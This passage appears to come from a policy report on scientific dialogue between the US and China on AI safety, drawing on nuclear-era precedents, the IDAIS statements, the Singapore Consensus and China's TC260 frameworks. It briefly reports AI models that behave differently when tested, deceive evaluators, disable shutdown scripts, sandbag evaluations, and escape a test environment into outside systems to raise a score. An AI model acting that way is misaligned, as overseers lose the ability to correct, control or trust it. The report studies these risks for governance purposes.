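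The Americans preferred a system called CORRTEX. Workers lowered a cable into a shaft a few yards from the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushed the cable. The speed of the crushing showed how powerful the blast was. The Soviets preferred to measure the tremors from farther away. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* that Moscow had dropped its objection that CORRTEX would bring American equipment close enough to spy on Soviet nuclear secrets.

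The first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second in September at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. Teams from both countries brought their own instruments to both tests. The Nevada explosion cost $25 million and was meant only to demonstrate the monitoring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. It must have been easier to let the Soviets in because the test wasn't a trial of a new weapon. At Semipalatinsk, the Soviets invited the Americans to drill a hole to their own standards with their own rig.

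The two sides then agreed on verification procedures, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Scientists deserve clearer credit here than in the other three precedents, because a specific technical dispute was holding up the treaty, specialists from both countries ran an experiment to resolve it, and ratification followed within about two years.

But the scientists were working for governments that already wanted an answer. Relations had improved after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, which made the experiment possible, and the US secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister signed the agreement to hold it. Both countries had also said since 1976 that they would respect the 150-kiloton limit, so ratification probably affected their confidence in each other more than their tests.

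Scientists outside government did similar work. In April 1988 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences planned to set off up to 15 tons of TNT in Nevada and record the tremors together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*. They could practice with conventional explosives, but only governments could allow foreign instruments at a nuclear test.

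Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the most important result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Those relationships, on which Ding's Russian case depends, proved useful a few years later, when the Soviet Union collapsed and the laboratories had to worry about the security of its weapons.

Technical contact seldom survived a political crisis on its own. American and Soviet experts exchanged information about nuclear reactor safety during the Cold War, but they stopped when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and resumed only after Gorbachev met Reagan in 1985, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*. The Chernobyl reactor exploded the following year. Nobody can know whether six more years of talks would have made a difference.

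### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. He said he had wanted to make the girls resistant to HIV. The news broke just before an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong, where he presented some of his data to a shocked audience. He had not published a paper, and he did not identify the parents.

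Scientists inside and outside China condemned the experiment at almost the same time. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed an open letter calling it crazy, and the organizers of the Hong Kong summit, who came from several countries, called it irresponsible. In March 2019, scientists from seven countries, including China, published a call in the journal Nature for a moratorium on making babies from edited embryos.

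China then tightened its rules. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019. Ministry guidelines had prohibited this use of edited embryos since 2003, but courts gave them little weight. An amendment to the criminal law that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime, in serious cases, to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. China's new civil code also set limits on research involving human genes and embryos. In July 2024, the science ministry published ethical guidelines that rule out clinical research on genetic changes that children would inherit.

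The scandal clearly led to the new rules, but foreign scientists' contribution is much harder to determine. Chinese researchers were furious without prompting, and the government had been embarrassed internationally. Foreign criticism probably deepened the embarrassment, and earlier international discussions gave Chinese officials a standard to borrow, but they might well have acted anyway.

Contact before the experiment accomplished less. In 2015, the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted a summit in Washington whose organizers concluded that such a pregnancy would be irresponsible until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui, who had trained at American universities, knew about these discussions and told several American scientists about his plans. Some objected in private, but none made the plans public. The scientists shared a norm and had advance warning,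 but they had no agreed way to report a colleague who was about to break the norm.

The Chinese government also gave up little by punishing him. Edited babies offered it no military advantage and not much commercial benefit, so scientists were pressing it to forbid something it had no strong wish to do. It would be far less receptive to a request to delay a leading AI model.

### How well does the comparison with AI hold up?

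The nuclear locks are an attractive model for AI because they made warheads safer, and learning how to lock a warhead did not help Soviet engineers build a more powerful one. AI safety research is often harder to separate from research that makes AI more capable. In one well-known method, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn clumsy text generators into products with an enormous market.

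RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the example of the locks to caution that, although the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, it might accidentally improve the competitor's AI. RAND therefore suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk management or incident reporting instead of technical matters.

This goes further than the precedent requires. The Kennedy administration was able to share a technical idea because it was simple and revealed little else. By Ding's reasoning, an AI developer should likewise be able to describe a simple precaution in a lecture, but should be much more careful about anything that requires months of working side by side. Talking about procedures has its own problems, since American and Chinese officials still have not said publicly which AI incidents they would report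 to each other. RAND does draw one encouraging lesson from the locks, that experts who already know each other can make later cooperation possible.

Ownership is another difference. President Kennedy could tell Moscow about the locks because they belonged to his government. The methods that make Claude or ChatGPT safer belong mostly to Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with each other as well as with Chinese companies. An American president would have to persuade the companies before sharing them. The companies can also share a method without waiting for a treaty, and they already publish a good deal of their safety research. So a scientific dialogue about AI has to give companies a reason to attend, which Pugwash never had to do for the owners of nuclear weapons.

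AI models are also easy to copy. A lock on a Soviet warhead protected Americans because the Soviet army guarded the warhead, and nobody could download a copy and remove the lock. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so the closest equivalent to a lock is a precaution the developer takes before publishing the weights.

The Joint Verification Experiment has its own limits as a precedent for AI. The scientists in Nevada only needed to measure the size of an explosion, and the physics was well understood. AI evaluators have no single number for how dangerous a model is, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Engineers are working on ways to verify claims about AI, but a joint experiment now would first have to establish whether the instruments work at all. Rivals could still reasonably do that together, since the Americans and Soviets tested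 each other's methods because they did not trust them in 1987.

Pugwash mattered partly because, as Rani points out, Soviet and American scientists in 1957 had almost no other chance to talk about nuclear strategy. Rani adds that American arguments were more persuasive when heard from a trusted person than when read in a journal. Today, AI researchers in Beijing and San Francisco can read each other's papers within hours and often write papers together. A new dialogue would therefore add less than Pugwash did, unless it dealt with things researchers leave out of their papers.

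The two countries' relative positions have also changed. When American and Chinese scientists began cooperating on nuclear matters in the 1970s, China was a latecomer eager to learn and the United States was far ahead, as Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time of the 1988 experiment. In AI the gap is only months, so Americans now have more to learn from the exchange, and more to fear from a leak, than they did then.

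Some of that nuclear contact continues. In July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and two Chinese organizations held a Track 2 dialogue on nuclear security at a center outside Beijing that the American and Chinese governments had opened together ten years earlier. Official cooperation has broken down, according to NTI (2026), but the experts have met several times since 2018. NTI says the meetings have produced shared insights and relationships, but does not claim that they have made any nuclear material more secure. The meetings may matter only if the two governments want to work together again, as Washington and Moscow did in 1987, and need people who already know each other.

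## What have scientists' dialogues with Chinese participants produced so far?

Since October 2023, senior Chinese and Western scientists have been meeting to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. They have issued five joint statements, and many of them have also worked on an international scientific report and a shared list of research priorities. Experts from rival countries can clearly agree on a good deal, but it is much harder to show that their agreement has changed what governments or companies do.

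### The five IDAIS statements

Four scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, organizes the meetings with local partners. Each meeting has ended with a statement.

| Meeting | Main subject | Main requests |
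|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, a third of research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | No AI that can copy or improve itself unaided, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Preparing for emergencies and verifying claims | An international body of safety authorities, proof of safety from developers, funds for research on verification |
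| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI models | Testing before release and monitoring after it, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | Testing and delayed release of dangerous models, access controls, filtering of training data, screening of DNA orders |

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The 19 signatories of its statement included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, the Berkeley research group that helped host the meeting. Their most concrete request was that leading developers spend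 at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that governments fund academic and nonprofit work in at least the same proportion.

The Oxford group also wanted developers to shut down any system that crossed a red line, but did not define the lines. The Beijing group listed them, and its signatories included the chief executive of Z.ai and ByteDance's head of research, so the list had some support from people who build models. The scientists then presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who reportedly liked it.

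The Venice meeting took up the problem of how to tell whether a model has crossed a red line. The signatories proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that show a model is getting close to a red line. A developer whose model passed a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is unlikely to cause harm. The signatories also wanted research into ways for one country to check another's claims, such as independent audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. They kept the spending target in a weaker form, calling for independent global funds that would "eventually" reach a third of AI research and development spending, rather than money from companies' budgets.

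In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels wrote that the Venice meeting produced the first consensus among leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. That is an exaggeration, because the Oxford signatories had already used the phrase. Gardels edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting.

In Shanghai the scientists shifted their focus from hypothetical risks to observed behavior, citing experiments in which models undermined their creators' attempts to control them. Shanghai AI Lab helped host the meeting, and its director, Zhou Bowen, attended.

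By the London meeting, held at the Royal Society from April 17 to 19, 2026, the signatories' main worry had become that terrorists, criminals and lone individuals would soon be able to do things that had once required a state. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. For open-weight models, they recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, but conceded that this would only slow its spread. They treated loss of control mostly as a later risk, for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

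Advances in AI probably explain most of this change of subject, since models became very good at hacking shortly before the London meeting. Politics may also have contributed, because the American and Chinese governments can both oppose terrorists without admitting that their own companies are reckless, while a demand to spend a third of research budgets on safety implies that every developer has neglected it.

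The London statement also shows how easily meaning can change in translation. Tsinghua published the English original and the official Chinese translation together in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). In the English, states should "commit to prevention efforts", but in the Chinese they should commit to working together on prevention. The English gives the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", and the Chinese as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference in numbers looks like a mistake, but the other difference matters because whether states should act together is one of the main questions in the debate.

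### The forecast about non-state attackers

The London signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year (by April 2027), which outsiders can try to check. They also thought some damage was now likely.

Others were giving similar warnings. Two days before the meeting, two British ministers told business leaders that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses in computer systems, which used to take rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). The US National Academies also expected AI to favor attackers in the near term. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, made a more cautious forecast. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it expected the most advanced AI-enabled operations to remain mostly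 with capable states, and other groups to use commercial or open-source tools to improve what they already did.

By early December 2026, the forecast looked right about access. Z.ai had delayed releasing GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, but anyone with suitable hardware could now run it. CrowdStrike had also reported attacks by hackers using DeepSeek's model.

It is less clear that anyone with "minimal capacity" can now attack like a state. CrowdStrike's announcement does not establish that the hackers were beginners. Kimi K3's one complete attack in the British and American tests was on a simulated network that nobody was defending, whereas a state's hackers have to get past defenders. The forecast was right about the direction, but the signatories never specified which state-level capabilities they meant, so they could claim success on fairly weak evidence.

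### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the scientific evidence, so its contributors do not have to agree on what governments should do. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content, according to the summary published by Bengio, the report's chair.

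China was one of the 29 countries that nominated someone. A government that does so supports the project without endorsing every finding. China's support is still useful because its officials would find it awkward to dismiss the evidence as an American invention.

Two research assistants at Fudan University in Shanghai published a commentary on the 2026 International AI Safety Report within weeks of its release (Liu and Yuan (2026), in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*). They introduced the report to readers as a guide to whether the world had become safer over the past year. Their commentary is evidence that Chinese academics are interested in the report, but it is weak evidence of whether ministers pay attention to it.

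### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore brought together researchers from both countries, and others, to agree on what AI safety research the world most needed. Their list, the Singapore Consensus, has three parts. Risk assessment covers how to measure the likelihood and severity of harm. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it, and check that it meets the specification. Control covers how to monitor a system after its release and intervene if something goes wrong.

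Singapore held a second meeting on May 18 and 19, 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It produced the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which adds a fourth part on societal resilience because efforts to prevent misuse were falling short. That part covers research on patching software faster and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. The principles are based partly on what leading developers already do, so they reflect practical experience.

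The Singapore organizers excluded policy research, whereas most of the IDAIS requests were directed at governments. Still, much of what the two groups asked for overlaps. For example, the Singapore contributors also wanted better filters for training data and tests of whether someone could retrain an open-weight model to do harm. They treated filtering as a research problem, while the London signatories called on developers to start filtering their data.

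Chinese experts helped run the process as well as taking part in it. Five of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee came from Chinese institutions, and one of the three lead writers worked for Concordia AI. Contributors included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group, Huawei, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. They worked alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes.

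Nobody on the list of contributors came from CAISI, the American government's institute, or from Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek. The companies' absence matters because the contributors made the safety of open-weight models a priority, and these three make many of the ones that worry foreign evaluators most. The participation of Alibaba, which makes Qwen, partly makes up for this, but the engineers who decided when to release Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 apparently did not take part.

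### Did the dialogues change Chinese policy?

These forums have influenced each other. The Venice signatories built on the Beijing red lines, and the *Singapore Consensus* is based partly on the *International AI Safety Report*. There is much less evidence that the forums have influenced anyone else.

The most promising place to look for an effect of these dialogues is a series of documents from TC260, the Chinese standards committee. The committee published its first AI safety governance framework in September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found that it discussed frontier risks at some length. The second version, published a year later, showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about losing control of AI, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

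The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes further by listing models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and others that performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads. Its principles include preventing loss of control and studying shared rules for catastrophic risks.

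Much of this resembles what the scientists said in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, attended the Shanghai meeting.

But the order of events proves little. TC260 has published a version every September, so any meeting in spring or summer would appear to have prompted the next one. TC260 attributes its examples of misbehaving models to industry reports. One example is a model that broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. This closely matches what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026, after all five IDAIS meetings.

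Knowing who drafted the framework does not settle the matter either. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data center of the national internet regulator, and says other research institutes and companies took part. Those could include IDAIS participants. Some of the framework's content certainly did not come from them, such as TC260's complaint, in the same catalog of risks, that certain countries use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

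The most direct testimony on why official Chinese views changed comes from a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, who thought they had changed largely because the technology had. The speaker also gave some credit to groups within China that had raised the issue and won some attention from the leadership. Those groups may well include the Chinese scientists who go to IDAIS. If so, the dialogues could have helped indirectly, by giving people like Yao and Xue Lan clearer proposals and the backing of famous foreign colleagues. That seems plausible, but officials could have gotten the same ideas without the dialogues. In 2026 Colville reported that Party cadres were studying foreign theories of catastrophic AI risk.

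Other evidence weighs against a strong influence. CAICT, whose staff went to Singapore, still ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. On September 14, 2026, the day TC260 published its new framework, China Daily dismissed calls by American AI executives for slower development as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Chinese state seems able to accept a warning about AI while rejecting the Americans who give it. No public document yet shows that Yao or anyone else carried a particular idea from an IDAIS meeting into a Chinese rule.

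### Did they change what companies do?

Shanghai AI Lab provides the closest match. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, which AI Frontiers described as building on the best practices of developers worldwide. The red and yellow lines in the lab's tests closely resemble the red lines and early-warning thresholds that the Venice signatories, who included two of the lab's researchers, had proposed ten months earlier. But American companies already had policies with similar thresholds, which the Venice signatories acknowledged building on, so the lab could have borrowed from the companies or from the Venice proposal.

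Chinese companies' joint promises are weaker evidence of the dialogues' influence. On July 26, 2025, CAICT and other institutions released new commitments in Shanghai, adding frontier risks and international cooperation to a text from December 2024 (IT Home, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, 2025). Bengio and Yao were at the event. The IDAIS meeting in the same city had ended the day before, so its statement can hardly have shaped a document that several institutions had to negotiate. Earlier IDAIS statements might have, but so might the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, which were a more obvious model. It is also unclear how much the promises changed the companies' behavior.

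Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3 also looks like something the London signatories wanted. The company's chief executive had signed the Beijing statement, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, had signed in Venice. But Z.ai also had the example of a competitor, Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos that spring for the same reason. Z.ai would probably have known about Mythos even if the London meeting had never happened.

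The clearest demand, that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety, had no visible effect. Nearly three years after the Oxford signatories made it, the 2026 Singapore Consensus stated that investment in AI's capabilities was still outpacing work on safety.

### Did they help bring the governments together?

Bessent's remark in May about keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors" came less than four weeks after the London meeting. The London signatories had asked for much the same thing and had said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility.

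They may have had some influence, since several of the Chinese signatories advise their government. But Mythos had alarmed people in both capitals that spring, and Bessent had reason to worry about terrorists with hacking tools even without the scientists' statement. Mythos could have prompted both the scientists and the governments, which would explain the timing at least as well. The case for influence would be stronger if the two governments had adopted something distinctive from the statement, such as the levels of hacking ability that would trigger a delay.

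### The same people, signing again

A skeptic could fairly object that these meetings bring together people who already agree. Six of the 14 members of the Singapore steering committee had signed the first IDAIS statement, and two more, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, had joined later IDAIS meetings. Bengio helped found IDAIS, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and sits on the Singapore committee. Because of this overlap, similar conclusions from the three forums are closer to one group's view than to three independent findings.

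The same problem affects what participants report about opinion in their countries. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ mainly in how they frame and rank them. Tse knows many experts on both sides, but an organizer of safety events mostly meets people who care about safety. Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to go to London to sign a warning.

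Still, the group has grown. Of the 33 people who signed in Venice, 14 had not signed either of the earlier statements, and they included a researcher from Anthropic and Tang Jie of Z.ai. It also matters that the regulars Yao, Xue and Zhou all have ties to the state. Even a meeting that changed none of their minds could give them a better-informed case to make at home, though the signatures don't show whether they make it.

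The other objection is that none of the five IDAIS statements reports an experiment that Chinese and Western participants ran together. The IDAIS scientists have made recommendations, whereas the American and Soviet teams of 1988 took measurements at each other's test sites. The Singapore Consensus is closer to research because it identifies problems for scientists to work on, but it does not assign or fund the work.

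There is some contact between the big meetings. In March 2026 a delegation from the Safe AI Forum held a seminar on safety with Yao and colleagues at Tsinghua's College of AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Visits like this could lead to joint experiments, but a seminar is a modest result after two and a half years.

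The Singapore AI Safety Institute report concluded that many recent AI incidents could have been prevented with existing methods, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If that is right, a lack of research was not the main obstacle to preventing those incidents, although research is where the dialogues have been most successful. Scientists from both countries can agree on what developers should do, but the developers who did not take part, and the governments that could compel them, have much less reason to listen.

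## Why is China outside the network of government AI safety institutes, and could it join?

To act on scientists' warnings, a government needs people who can test AI models, and several governments now employ such people in AI safety institutes. Ten of these institutes have worked together in the Network since November 2024. China is not a member, although it has had an official counterpart to these institutes since February 2025.

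### What the members do together

The Network is more a series of meetings than an organization. Just before the Network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) pointed out that the Network had no secretariat and no formal procedure for deciding who could join. The American and British institutes did most of the organizing.

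In December 2025 the American institute hosted the members in San Diego, alongside a large machine-learning conference. They renamed the Network and agreed on some principles of good testing, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they begin, publish enough for others to repeat the test, and check transcripts for mistakes. They should also test in different languages, because a model's safeguards may not work equally well in all of them. The members left open how much to reveal about tests of dangerous abilities.

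The network's members finished their first best-practice guidance around the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. According to AISI, it is for outside evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, eliciting a model's best performance and keeping useful logs. Some institutes also published papers on questions left over from the San Diego meeting. Singapore's is about testing a complete AI system instead of the model alone, and France's is about what to test first when time and computing power are short. The members plan to work on agents next.

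People in China can read all of this. Shanghai AI Lab has used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, for its own evaluations, according to AI Frontiers.

A non-member mainly misses the material that the institutes don't publish. Canada's institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and method, but it would withhold datasets on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with details of jailbreaks. Members have also run joint tests. If two institutes get different scores for the same model, they can ask each other why, whereas an outsider can only consult the published method.

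Membership does not bring access to unreleased models, however, because companies give that access to individual governments. The American institute has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Adan and colleagues advised against extending such agreements to the whole Network, because the information may be too sensitive even for some of its core members. China therefore loses less by being outside, and the members would risk less by letting it in, than if membership included this access.

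China's bigger loss may be influence over testing standards. If regulators start to require tests that follow the Network's guidance, Chinese companies will have to meet standards that no Chinese evaluator helped write. The Network's members also miss out on test results that CAICT and other Chinese bodies have not published.

### Why China is absent

China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the statement in which other governments agreed to create the Network. DigiChina collected explanations that observers gave in private: Chinese officials may have been too slow to set up an institute, the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Beijing may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. ChinaTalk took this fear seriously, because it would be embarrassing for China to copy a Western model in order to join a Western-led group and then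 be turned away.

In 2024 it was also unclear whom to invite. Elmgren and Guest's survey had found several candidates. Singer and colleagues describe groups in Beijing and Shanghai that seemed to be competing to become the national institute, and websites that claimed to represent a national institute before one existed.

CnAISDA made its debut in February 2025, so the lack of a Chinese counterpart is no longer a good explanation. American reluctance now explains more. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government said that its institute takes part to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The same government seems unlikely to welcome China to the next meeting.

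The other members' views are less clear. Britain invited China to Bletchley in 2023 despite fierce opposition, but no member seems to have campaigned publicly for China to join the Network, and China doesn't seem to have applied publicly. The United States is willing to discuss tests with China in some settings, since Bessent has said that the two governments will do so in their own dialogue. American officials may prefer talks where they don't have to share the agenda with nine other members.

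### China's counterpart

CnAISDA has eight members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID, which is under the industry ministry, is an unusual member. Singer and colleagues found that it had little to do with AI and that part of its work serves the military industry.

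CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government, according to Singer and colleagues. By forming a coalition, China avoided having to choose one of the rival institutions. This structure should not in itself keep China out of the Network, because Canada and France, which are both members, also divided the work among existing institutions.

Resources are a bigger difference. The British institute started with a budget of £50 million a year and has had more than 100 staff, whereas CnAISDA had no budget or staff of its own in 2025. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* described it as a loose network and not really an organization. It does have the government's support, though. Fu Ying said so at its launch, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, later confirmed it, according to AI Frontiers.

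At the launch in Paris, CnAISDA proposed that safety institutes around the world share good practice, with the United Nations as the central forum. It also wanted the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". This goal is surprising because Chinese companies give away many of their best models. In a newspaper article the same week, Fu defended open-source models. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that outsiders can find their problems more easily.

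Since then CnAISDA has been most visible at home. It hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. China kept a lower profile at the AI summit in India in February 2026, where its delegation was smaller than in Paris and mostly repeated past positions, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

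On July 18, 2026, CnAISDA held a closed evening meeting in Shanghai on evaluation and standards. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. All four countries belong to the Network, but it is unclear whether any of the foreign attendees worked for a safety institute. Andrew Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation, and participants discussed whether countries could recognize each other's standards. The technical speakers came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, and there is still no public sign that CnAISDA tests models itself.

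### Four ways to bring China in

Adan and colleagues suggested that the Network create several levels of membership, so that it could work with China on some subjects without committing to work on others. There are four main options, including links outside the Network.

| Arrangement | What Chinese participants would get | Main cost | Who favors it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | A vote, the chance to lead working groups, and everything members share | Members would share less, and the United States might leave | DigiChina sees CnAISDA as a bid for a seat, but no member has publicly backed one |
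| Associate or observer status | Some meetings and some shared material, without a vote | Beijing might resent the lower rank | Adan and colleagues |
| A place in a single project | Work on one test or guide for a limited time | Little say over the agenda, and new negotiations each time | Adan and colleagues, partly as a trial |
| Links through Singapore or Britain | Contact with one institute, which could pass on some results | The go-between could lose American trust | Singer and colleagues see openings here |

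Full membership for China is unrealistic for now because of how the current members would react. If the American delegates shared less in front of a Chinese delegation, every other institute would learn less from them about the leading closed models. Members might also disagree about what to test for, because Chinese regulators count political censorship as part of safety. That disagreement might cause less trouble in the Network than in a negotiation over rules, because the Network's guidance covers how to run a test, not which answers count as harmful.

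Bletchley is a precedent for observer status, since the British hosts invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. Adan and colleagues named Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua as possible observers, but that was before CnAISDA existed. If the Network picked individual institutions now, it would bypass the body that China created to deal with foreign institutes. If it invited all of CnAISDA, it would be admitting CCID, which does military work, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has been on a US trade blacklist since March 2025. The Network could avoid both problems by asking CnAISDA for specific evaluators, but Beijing might still refuse anything less than the equal standing that Cai Cuihong demands.

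A single project would be easier to arrange and to abandon. Adan and colleagues argue that if it went badly, the difficulties would end with the project, and the members would know more about whether to try again. The project might test models in Chinese. The members already agree that evaluators should consider different languages, and researchers could compare how reliably models refuse ordinary harmful requests in Mandarin and English without exchanging any information about weapons. A joint test of hacking or biological abilities would be a much worse first project, because it could teach a rival how to get better performance from its own models.

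Singapore or Britain could also work with Chinese evaluators without asking the rest of the Network. Singapore has collaborated with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, and the British institute has approached Chinese organizations, according to Singer and colleagues. But a go-between can't pass on what either side told it in confidence, so American and Chinese evaluators would still mostly compare published results. Britain has the most to gain and lose, because as coordinator it could bring useful lessons back to the Network, but it depends on American cooperation to keep the Network going.

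The most practical first step is probably a small project that Singapore hosts for whichever institutes want to join. The United States would not have to take part or approve, though it could still show its displeasure.

### Forums that already include China

China participates fully in the United Nations' work on AI. The UN's scientific panel, which has two Chinese members, presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Tanner and colleagues report that, according to the panel, the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the panel's evidence.

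Governments discussed the report on July 6 and 7 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 UN members. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked mainly about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments had ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At a Brookings discussion later that month, some participants called the Geneva talks abstract. The UN has so far authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The dialogue gives small countries a say that the Network does not, but diplomats from 193 countries are unlikely to resolve technical questions such as why two laboratories got different scores on a hacking test.

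The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's own project, proposed by Premier Li Qiang in July 2025. By August 2026 it had grown from 29 signatories to 38 founding members, and in November China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to China's Foreign Ministry. WAICO has since held its first summit, in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

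Each country has one vote on WAICO's council, which needs a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus. Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an opinion article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, explains that WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It plans to help align technical standards but has no permanent, independent body of scientific experts. Its main purpose is to help developing countries catch up in AI, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Some participants in the Brookings discussion thought WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. Evaluators would not yet find many colleagues there to compare tests with.

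No G7 country has joined WAICO, but its membership overlaps with the Network's. Kenya belongs to the Network and was among WAICO's first signatories, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026). Singapore was still considering an invitation when Sytnik wrote. She reports that the United States has drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains that includes Singapore. China, by contrast, has invited the United States to join WAICO. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, made the offer shortly before the Shenzhen summit in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

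### Did exclusion push China to build rival bodies?

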